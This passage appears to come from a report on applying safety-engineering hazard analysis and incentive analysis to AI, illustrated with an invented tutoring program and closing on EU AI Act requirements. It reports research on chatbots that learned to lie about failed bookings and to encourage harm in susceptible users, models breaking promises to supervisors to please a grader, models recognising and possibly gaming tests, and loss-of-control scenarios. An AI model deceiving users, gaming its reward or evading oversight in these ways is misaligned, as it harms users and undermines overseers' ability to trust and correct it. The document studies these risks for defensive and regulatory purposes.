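| Not given | The program does not offer unfamiliar problems when the pupil can already do the routine sums [H1] |
| Given | The program offers another set of easy sums when the pupil has already mastered that form [H1, H2] |
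| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The program offers the first word problem on fractions after the class has moved on to decimals [H1] |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The program keeps a practice session going when the pupil has other homework to finish [H3] |

Every entry states a context, because engineers would never have included a command that was always unsafe. The company can't remove the second entry by arguing that a teacher would notice, because STPA is a worst-case method and in the worst case the teacher wouldn't notice.

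The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe one would have no effect. The incentive analysis belongs in this step. For example, the program might offer more easy sums to a pupil who has mastered them because it never received the pupil's latest marks, or because it interpreted them incorrectly and still rates the pupil as weak. It might also rate the pupil correctly but offer the sums anyway because they earn more reward.

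An engineer can find the first two explanations by following the feedback round the loop. The third concerns the control algorithm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways a control algorithm can be inadequate: its specification is flawed, its implementation is flawed, or changes over time have made it unsuitable. A bad proxy is a flaw in the specification. The incentive analysis shows where the flaw is and which path through the diagram lets the system gain from it.

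*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of constructing scenarios, partly because newcomers get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Reviewers can also check for gaps using an incentive analysis. For each incentive it lists, the hazard analysis should contain either a loss scenario or a reason why the incentive is harmless.

Here is one completed row, turned on its side to fit the page. The points come from the invented figures used earlier.

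| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Losses | L1, L2 |
| Hazard | H2: Quiz marks overstate what the pupil can do |
| Unsafe control action | The program offers another set of easy sums when the pupil has already mastered that form |
| Loss scenario | The program rates the pupil correctly. It offers easy sums because familiarity with the question form raises the quiz mark, and therefore the reward |
| Source of the scenario | Incentive analysis: exercises → familiarity → quiz mark → reward. Drilling earns 14 points more than hard problems |
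| Constraint | The reward must not favour repeating a form that the pupil has mastered |
| Design change | Replace the Friday quiz in the reward with an independent exam that varies its question forms |
| Check | In a pilot, count the easy sets offered to pupils who have mastered the form, and test those pupils on unfamiliar problems |
| Decision | The head of product signs. The launch waits if drilling still earns more |

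Each analysis also fills a gap in the other. L3 in the hazard analysis covers the falling history mark, which an incentive analysis alone would miss. The incentive analysis identifies a cause, the reward for minutes of use.

The ranking of controls in ISO 14971 matters even more here than it does for a syringe. Suppose the company keeps the reward and adds a protective measure, such as a rule that the program may offer no more than two easy sets in a row. The reward still favours drilling, so further training may teach the program to insert one trivial word problem after every second set, which obeys the rule and changes almost nothing for the pupil. A warning to teachers that marks may be inflated would be weaker still. Changing the reward is the stronger control because it removes the program's incentive to get round the rule.

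### Trials on AI systems

Engineers who add AI to industrial equipment already use STPA, as in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026). The losses in that setting are familiar, but it is less clear whether these techniques suit social harms.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI. The interviewers spent about five minutes explaining each of two techniques, FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with that of a new surgical technique, and then ten minutes discussing it. The practitioners liked the structure, and many liked that STPA begins with the people affected. Much of their doubt was about their own employers, where product teams get credit for launches. One product manager said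 companies would have to "dramatically change the incentive structure" before engineers took part in such analyses.

These were first impressions from people with no training in safety engineering, and the interviews left too little time for them to comment properly on loss scenarios, the step that matters most for incentives. An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, based on eight interviews, concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

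The 2023 study is better evidence because some of the same researchers then tried both techniques themselves. Rismani and colleagues examined an image generator at three stages: preparation of the training data, integration with content filters, and use by a film-maker. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 developers and evaluators. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each technique at each stage. FMEA produced 47 failure modes in all, and STPA happened to produce the same number of unsafe control actions.

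Both techniques showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words could also remove new English ones, many of which originate in marginalised groups. Only STPA found problems between teams, such as the ethics team sending its filtering requirements too late for anyone to use. Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against published work, which had already reported some of the problems. They acknowledge that fuller validation is hard because the analysis predicts failures that have not yet happened. However, the study has no comparison group, so 12 hours of unstructured thought might have found as many problems. The researchers also left out the image model's architecture, which they found hard to break into parts or draw as a control structure. An incentive analysis avoids that difficulty because it treats the model as a single decision and starts from the objective.

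Later work applies STPA to loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Barrett and colleagues compiled a table of causes to prompt analysts and demonstrated it on an intelligence agency using AI agents to monitor chats. In one entry, about a kill switch, the AI has goals its designers did not intend and obeys commands only when they do not interfere with those goals. The table lists "outer misalignment" as one of the causes, meaning that the specified objective differs from what the designers want. The framework is not meant to solve alignment, so an analyst still needs a way to find out whether a particular system's objective has that flaw. An incentive analysis is one way, but it would have to be done before the framework is applied, because the framework covers only systems already in operation.

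*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models a generic AI company whose own agent writes code for it. The paper sets FMEA aside because it deals with parts one at a time. Using STPA, it finds, for instance, that an order to stop the agent could be correct and still come too late because of slow approval or delayed monitoring. It also uses System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which looks for gaps in a plan on paper, and finds that published safety frameworks provide for pausing or restricting a system without naming who would do it. Finally, it uses the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into an accident. This shows that the agent's code gradually becomes part of the tests and baselines that reviewers use to judge its later code, a loop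 much like the tutoring program's quiz.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that any of these hazards occur in practice. They also say that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same sources. That is awkward for a regulator who hopes competent analysts will produce similar lists. STPA's cross-references at least let a reviewer see where two analyses diverged, which an unstructured report wouldn't.

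### Where the comparison with other products is weaker

Analyzing a design early and tracing each harm to a design decision both work well for AI, but assigning probabilities does not. ISO 14971 defines risk partly by how probable the harm is, and for many AI harms nobody knows how often they occur. Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank their hazards, because figures derived from public information would give a false impression of precision.

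Safety engineers reply that the figures were often poor to begin with. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The calculations assume that parts fail at random, but software doesn't fail at random, so STPA leaves probabilities out. That is sensible when searching for hazards, but it gives officials no threshold for refusing a product.

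Device makers may split the probability of a harm into two factors, which partly solves the problem of estimating it for incentives, because neither factor requires decades of accident records. For the tutoring program, the first factor is how often it gives easy sums to pupils who have mastered them. If the program learned in training that this increases its reward, it probably does it nearly always, and the logs of a pilot would show this. The second is the chance that a pupil taught this way can't solve an unfamiliar problem in June, which the company can estimate with an independent test.

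Harm to what people want or believe is harder to fit into a hazard analysis. ISO 14971 defines harm as damage to people's health, property or the environment, so a child who wrongly thinks she understands fractions has not been harmed under that definition. STPA has no such limit. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, counts loss of fairness as well as loss of assets.

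After widening the definition, the analyst still has to word the hazard. For the news feed that gains clicks by shifting opinions, "The reader's opinions have changed" is too broad, because good journalism also changes opinions, and Leveson and Thomas advise against listing a state that the system must enter to do its job. "The reader's opinions have moved further than they would have with posts in date order" is better, and researchers could test it. But someone has to justify date order as the baseline and say how far is too far, and the feed may already have shaped the opinions of the readers the company consults. Rismani and colleagues concede in their interview study that neither technique can settle whether a technology is good for society.

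The last difficulty is that an AI system, unlike a valve, may get better at evading a safety device during training, as with the rule about easy sets. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent adapting strategically to evade monitoring would violate that assumption.

Still, safety engineers have long dealt with one component that adapts, the human operator. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, though the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. The simulator didn't show the small dip of the nose as a plane comes to a stop, so the pilots braked harder and for longer. Stronger pedals or stricter training would have left that cause in place. Leveson and Thomas recommend correcting the feedback, which is the same kind of repair as changing the tutoring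 program's reward.

It is uncertain how far the parallel with people extends. Barrett and colleagues note that STPA already handles cases where a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, such as a chief executive in charge of thousands of staff. But they concede that AI may differ from people in its speed, how hard it optimises and the scale on which it can deceive. They leave open whether the approach would work for systems far more capable than today's.

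## How to test whether the predicted incentive shows up in behaviour

According to the incentive analysis, training the tutoring program on quiz marks and minutes will make it give easy sums to pupils who have already mastered them. The hazard analysis lists this predicted behaviour as a cause of harm. If trained systems usually did not behave as their incentives would suggest, or did harm that no incentive could explain, companies would be documenting the wrong risks. Researchers have tested such predictions since at least 2020, first on toy programs and simulated people, and more recently on intermediate versions of a commercial language model.

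### Incentives that a system may never use

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise a system's score. The incentive is "revealed" if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour at a rate above chance. A system "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way. The graph tests on a causal influence diagram check only whether an incentive is present.

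To study the rest, the researchers built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a system should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less in the next round, so a program that does this improves its accuracy by changing its own data.

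In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. The designers credit each move only with the reward from the current round, so the agent should never cooperate.

Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, but large populations often failed the tests, partly because copies that had invested in later rounds had better scores at selection time. A company does a similar selection by hand when it tries two versions of its app each month and keeps whichever held users longer.

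Q-learning, a common algorithm, failed the second test without any such selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so most of the good rounds came while it was cooperating, and it attributed the rewards to cooperation. An analyst who diagrammed only the current round would have found no path from the agent's move to the next round's reward, and would have cleared the design. The graph tests describe the best policy for an objective, but a learning algorithm may settle on a different one.

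The researchers also simulated a news recommender, running 20 trials of each training method with matching random seeds. Readers' interests changed faster and further under population-based training. The difference appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so a test on an early, inaccurate version would have been falsely reassuring.

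### Polarising simulated readers

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) used a causal influence diagram to identify an instrumental control incentive over readers' opinions. They then trained a recommender to test whether this incentive would show up in its behaviour.

The recommender sends each simulated reader 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side makes the reader more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a ceiling of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research suggesting that heavy exposure to opposing views can polarise people. If a strong left reader reached the ceiling halfway through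 and the last 15 articles were all left-wing, those articles would get about 11 clicks instead of 6.

With left-wing readers, the trained recommender tried out left-wing and centrist articles for most of the first quarter. In the second quarter it sent mainly right-wing articles, which these readers rarely clicked, and in the second half it switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. With a centrist, whose opinions it could not usefully shift, it recommended what the reader already liked. The polarising strategy appeared only where using articles to change opinions could increase clicks, as the diagram predicts. The same phases appeared with types of reader absent from training.

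The polarising strategy earned few extra clicks. A crude recommender that chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source did about as well. Repeated retraining still led to the polarising strategy, so an analyst who calculates that manipulation would add little reward can't assume that training won't produce it. The experiment shows that a learning algorithm can find such a path, but not how strong the path is in real readers, because the researchers wrote the polarisation rule into the simulation.

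### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction that training a language model on users' ratings rewards whatever influences those users. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

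In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, simulated users talked about their problems as they would to a therapist. The chatbot learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use because these users gave higher ratings when it agreed with them.

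Few real users would rate a therapist that way, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave nearly everyone else proper advice. The other 98% serve as a comparison group, like the centrist reader, because harmful encouragement would not have earned a good rating from them.

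Standard safety tests often missed the change. Scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often barely moved, even when every user in training was susceptible. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the benchmark scores. A regulator who relied on those scores would have judged the model safer than it was.

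Filtering out harmful conversations during training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then discouraged users from booking. An incentive analysis would predict this kind of substitution, because training still rewarded the chatbot when users were satisfied.

The experiments did not confirm the theoretical prediction that longer planning horizons make manipulation worse, because training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. All the users were simulated, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. The main result also held for Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Those models are small and old by today's standards, but more recent work on a much more capable model, described below, points to the same conclusion.

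### When training teaches a different goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoids obstacles and earns points only by collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin on the way. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

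In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the objective. The reward in CoinRun was correct, and an incentive analysis would have found an incentive to reach the coin. But running right earned just as much reward during training and was apparently easier to learn.

Another of their games rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were now useless. An incentive analysis would have identified the right variable, since the agent needed keys to open chests and earn reward. But it would not have predicted that the agent would go on collecting keys it could not use.

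Similarly, suppose the company trains the tutoring program in schools with a Friday quiz and then sells it to a school without one. Drilling no longer raises any mark, but the program may still drill students. Correcting the written reward does not change a program that has already finished training.

More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. An analyst can therefore identify features that always occurred together in training but may occur separately in use, and test the system on cases where they do.

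### Whether trained systems pursue the reward itself

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is a signal the training procedure uses to adjust a system, not what the trained system seeks. The trained system can behave in ways that earn high reward without representing reward at all. The tutoring program, for example, could have learned to offer drills without representing a score.

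Turner's argument is compatible with the basic prediction, because the incentive still explains why training produced the drills, but it limits how far that prediction extends. After training, a new way to raise the score might appear, such as a fault that lets the program edit its own quiz marks. A program that had learned to pursue the score might look for it, but one that had only learned to offer drills would not.

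In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested which of these descriptions fits a large language model. They used checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3, from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work in training) rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped.

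Both copies were then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they could complete the task only by using it. When the copies came from a late checkpoint, the one told in its reading that the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the one told that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

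The researchers repeated the comparison with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, leadership or EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other three, the results changed much less during training, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anything it read.

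They also checked the method on models whose loyalties they knew. It mostly identified models they had trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. In a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. A second cheating model showed a smaller rise, from 2 points to 15.

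The evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, but it shows that Turner's description does not fit every trained system. Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can earn high reward without representing it, and they measure to what extent a particular model does represent it.

*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason for the trend. Its hypothesis, based on a mathematical toy model, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A model trained on many tasks can't rely on a separate trick for each one, but working out what the grader rewards helps it with all of them. If the hypothesis is right, a tutoring program trained only to choose fractions exercises is unlikely to become a reward-seeker, and a general chatbot trained on thousands of tasks is more likely to.

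Training can also spread behaviour that has no incentive behind it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology to training, with reward in place of reproductive success. The equation relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. In a small simulation, traits that merely correlated with reward became more common. If the tutoring program's easy sets happened to have cartoon illustrations, training could increase the number of cartoons even if cartoons had no effect on marks or minutes. The diagram would contain no path from cartoons to reward, so the incentive analysis would not predict the increase.

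In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed, according to Højmark and colleagues, that rewarding a model for cheating can also make it misbehave on prompts unlike those in its training. An incentive analysis would have predicted the cheating but not the later misbehaviour, which was not rewarded. A company that finds a flaw in its reward therefore needs to test for more than the behaviour the flaw directly rewards.

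### Incentive and intention

An incentive is a property of the design, whether or not the finished system acts on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intention in terms of why a particular system chose its action. Under this definition, a system intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends the payment, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He does not intend the damage to the car, even though he knows it will happen, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. A rule covering only intended effects would therefore leave out harm that a system predictably causes as a side effect.

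The definition can be tested without access to a system's inner workings, by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the original CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running right. But an agent trained with varied coin positions changed course.

The paper applies the same test to GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this definition, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

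The test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of this result is that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. More likely, the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about. The paper proves that its behavioural test and its definition agree only for a system that makes the best choice under every change and alters its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

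The company could guarantee the tutoring program's pupils full marks on Friday whatever they practise. But if the program receives no information about the guarantee, it will go on drilling them. The test would then find no intention, even though the pupils would be just as badly taught. A regulator concerned with harm would learn more by testing whether the company's choice of reward produced the drills, which requires comparing two programs trained with different rewards.

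### A test protocol

Kasirzadeh and Evans define such a comparison. A recommender "exploits" the path through readers' opinions if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. A company could adapt this into the following procedure:

1. Before testing, write down what the system should influence, in whom, in which direction, and how large an effect would matter. For example: "The program gives easy sums to pupils who have mastered them at least 10 percentage points more often than it would if familiarity with the question form did not affect its reward."
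2. Train a second version with the same data, algorithm and amount of training, but with that one path cut.
3. Repeat the training of both versions several times, with matching random seeds.
4. Train a further version deliberately to misbehave in the predicted way, and confirm that the test detects it.
5. Measure both the behaviour and the thing it should influence, overall and in the groups most likely to be susceptible.
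6. Report the difference between the versions, the uncertainty around it, and the smallest effect the test could reliably have found.

Cutting only one path is hard. If the company replaced the Friday quiz with unfamiliar problems, it would remove the advantage of familiarity, but it would also stop easy practice from leading to an easier quiz. If drilling then fell, the company could not tell which change was responsible. It could separate the two effects by training a third version, with quizzes that keep the familiar form but have a fixed difficulty.

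Varying the strength of a path can be more informative than cutting it. With an independent exam in place of the quiz, the invented figures used earlier imply that the program should prefer hard problems when each minute of use earns less than 1.5 points, and drills when it earns more. The company could train one version at 1 point per minute and another at 2. If the first version chose hard problems and the second chose drills, that would strongly support the diagram and the figures. If both versions chose drills, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

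A company may be able to afford to retrain a fractions tutor twenty times, but not a large language model. As a substitute, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader and leave the rest of its training alone. They first changed the belief about one party at a time, but the results were useless because a model that read that EU law favoured a certain coding style concluded that OpenAI's leadership must favour it too. They solved this by giving two parties conflicting preferences. However, their method measures sensitivity to the grader, so a company would still need a separate test for a specific influence such as flattery.

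Measuring what the system has an incentive to influence, as well as the predicted behaviour, guards against missing a different behaviour that has the same effect. A company that counted only false booking confirmations would have wrongly reported that Williams and colleagues' filter worked.

The number of pupils needed depends on the size of the effect the test should detect. Suppose the version with the path cut gives easy sums to 30% of pupils who have mastered them, and the company wants to detect a rise to 40%. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large if it exists (80% power). That takes about 360 pupils for each version, with one exercise set from each pupil.

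Now suppose the program treats 98% of pupils normally but always drills the other 2%, perhaps those who give up easily. The overall rate rises only from 30% to 31.4%, and detecting that would take about 17,000 pupils per version. If the company instead identified the susceptible pupils in advance and tested them separately, ten per version would be plenty. The incentive analysis can help identify these pupils by suggesting whose behaviour would be most profitable to influence.

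A test needs enough training runs as well as enough pupils. Three of Krueger and colleagues' five Q-learning runs went wrong. If that is the true rate, a company that trained such a system once would have a 40% chance of seeing no problem, however many pupils it then tested. With five runs, the chance falls to about 1%.

A difference in percentage points can also mislead when the behaviour is rare. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 48% to 52% are both 4 points, but the odds go up about fivefold in the first case and by less than a fifth in the second. Højmark and colleagues report their main comparisons in log-odds for this reason. A regulator would probably want both measures, because percentage points show how many more people the system affects.

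Some of these tests would expose real pupils to a version that the company expects to teach them badly. Williams and colleagues say they simulated their users partly for ethical reasons. A company could run most of its tests on simulated pupils, then run a short pilot, with consent and a rule for stopping early, to check whether real children respond the same way.

### What a null result shows

Suppose the company tests 360 pupils with each version and finds that 31% get easy sums under the original reward and 30% with the path cut. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 points fewer to 8 points more under the original reward. That is good evidence against the 10-point effect the company said would matter, but not against a 5-point effect. Giving only "no significant difference" in the report would hide this.

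Even a narrow interval applies only to the system, people and conditions tested. Krueger and colleagues' weaker recommenders didn't exploit an incentive that stronger ones did. A null result from this year's tutoring program is therefore weak evidence about a more capable successor with the same reward. The test may also have missed the susceptible pupils, because a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

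If the test finds nothing, the test may have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method extensively before they got reliable results. They warn that if the method found nothing in a new model, it would be hard to tell whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the set-up was poor. Sometimes a model could recall the invented preferences when asked directly but did not mention them during a task. Testing the version trained to misbehave helps, because a test that misses known misconduct can't show that another model is free of it. Catching that misconduct is only limited reassurance, though, since misbehaviour planted by a little extra training may be easier to detect than the kind that develops over a long training run.

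Language models are also harder to test because some of them recognise tests. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another called the stated preference a trap. The tendency the test was meant to detect can therefore produce answers that look like good behaviour, so a null result from a model that suspects a test is almost no evidence that the tendency is absent. Bad behaviour from such a model is stronger evidence, although the model may still be doing what it thinks the tester wants.

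The researchers got around this by training the beliefs into the models, so that the prompt contained no clue. They searched the models' responses for signs of doubt about the planted beliefs and found no clear cases. They are unsure this will last, because a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise behave.

Reading a model's reasoning for mentions of a test helps, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about grading. A company can also compare behaviour in the formal test with behaviour in ordinary use, on tasks as similar as possible. If a chatbot flatters users less in the test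 than in everyday conversations, the hazard analysis should use the everyday figure.

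## What the EU AI Act already requires

From 2 December 2027, the company that makes the tutoring program will have to describe in writing what the program is designed to optimise for. The AI Act does not explicitly require the company to work out what that objective rewards the program for influencing. But the company will also have to look for foreseeable risks, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it can do that for an adaptive tutor without something close to an incentive analysis.

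### The amended text and its dates

The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation's preamble gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes, because the delay left companies with a heavier burden than expected. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. The amendment delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

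The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) merges the changes into the Act's full text. Article 9, on risk management, has the same wording as in 2024.

### Stating the objective

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must draw up technical documentation covering the system's design, testing and risks. Annex IV of the Act lists what the documentation must contain. Point 2(b) includes the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for".

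The tutoring company could meet that last requirement with one sentence: "The program maximises the weekly quiz mark plus 0.2 points for each minute of use." It could also explain why it counts minutes. Both statements would be true, but an official could read them without realising that the formula favours easy drills.

Under point 3 of the same annex, the company must also describe "foreseeable unintended outcomes" and sources of risk. It should include the easy drills if it knows about them. But the annex doesn't require the company to show how it worked out the unintended outcomes from the objective, as an incentive analysis would. A company that never did this could submit a short list in good faith.

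Article 10 comes closer to the problem of proxies, because it requires providers to record their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". If the company trained the program on past quiz marks, it would have to write down that it treats those marks as a measure of understanding. But this duty applies to data sets, so it would not obviously cover minutes of use that the program collects as a reward while it runs.

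Annex XI contains a similar requirement for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. A developer has to document what the model is designed to optimise for and provide this to the authorities on request. It could write that it trained the model first to predict the next word and then to produce answers that people prefer. The second stage can reward flattery as well as accuracy, but the developer could state the objective correctly without mentioning this.

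Many makers of school software are small. Under the amended Article 11, small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form that the Commission must produce. That form will determine how much they have to write about the objective.

### Article 9, step by step

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life.

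The provider first identifies the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Incentive problems fit this step well, because the tutoring program offers easy drills even when pupils and teachers use it as the company intended. It's less clear that bad teaching counts as a harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to education, and the Act's preamble mentions that right in explaining why some educational AI is high-risk. A pupil who ends the year unable to add fractions, with a good grade that hides it, could plausibly claim a harm to that right, though one who was only bored for a fortnight probably couldn't.

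The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the Act, such misuse includes predictable human behaviour that departs from the system's intended purpose. For example, pupils might learn to close the laptop whenever they want easier exercises. After launch, the provider must also evaluate risks found in monitoring data.

Next, the company adopts measures against the risks it identified in the first step. Article 9(3) limits the whole process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development or design, or by supplying technical information. The company therefore isn't responsible for a pupil having nowhere quiet to work. But a risk caused by the reward formula is clearly covered, because the company wrote that formula.

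Article 9(5) ranks the measures in much the same order as the medical device standard ISO 14971:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Add controls for risks that the provider can't eliminate.
3. Give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system.

Under this ranking, the company should change the reward before it considers capping the number of easy sets or warning teachers about inflated marks. The text refers to technical feasibility but not to cost, so a company that kept the Friday quiz in the reward because an independent exam was more expensive would have a weak argument. A regulator might still accept some weighing of costs when deciding what counts as adequate design.

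Finally, the provider must test the system before it reaches the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Setting them in advance is good experimental practice, but the provider chooses the metric. Suppose the tutoring company requires pupils to average at least 70 on the Friday quiz. With the invented figures used earlier, a program that drills pupils passes with 74, and one that gives them hard problems fails with 62. If the company instead requires an average of 65 on an independent exam that tracks understanding, the drilling program fails with 55 and the other passes with 70.

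The metrics have to suit the system's intended purpose, but the provider writes the description of that purpose. If the purpose is "to raise quiz marks", the drills are a success, but if it is "to teach mathematics", an official can ask why the provider tested only quiz marks. Point 4 of Annex IV helps the official by requiring the provider to explain in its documentation why its performance metrics are appropriate.

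Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, and their instructions for use must describe foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. If the company knows about the drills and can't eliminate them, it has to tell the school.

### Feedback loops under Article 15

Under Article 15, if a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, the provider must design it to eliminate or minimize the risk that biased outputs will feed into the data the system uses later. The standard example is software that sends police patrols to districts with many recorded crimes. The extra patrols record more crimes there, and the software learns to send even more patrols.

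The tutoring program has a loop of this kind if it keeps learning in the classroom. It chooses what the pupil practises, the quiz covers what the pupil has practised, and the program learns from the quiz mark which exercises to choose next. The company would probably have to deal with this loop if a quiz mark inflated by easy practice counts as biased.

If the company stops the program from learning before selling it, the duty no longer applies, but the drills remain. A system can learn to influence people in the laboratory and keep doing so for years without further learning. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained on simulated readers would have done this. Article 15 therefore covers only some incentive problems, and it requires companies to remedy those problems but not to explain the incentive behind them.

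### The ban on manipulative systems

Article 5 bans certain practices outright, whether or not a system is high-risk. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". For the ban to apply, several other conditions must hold:

- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
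- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

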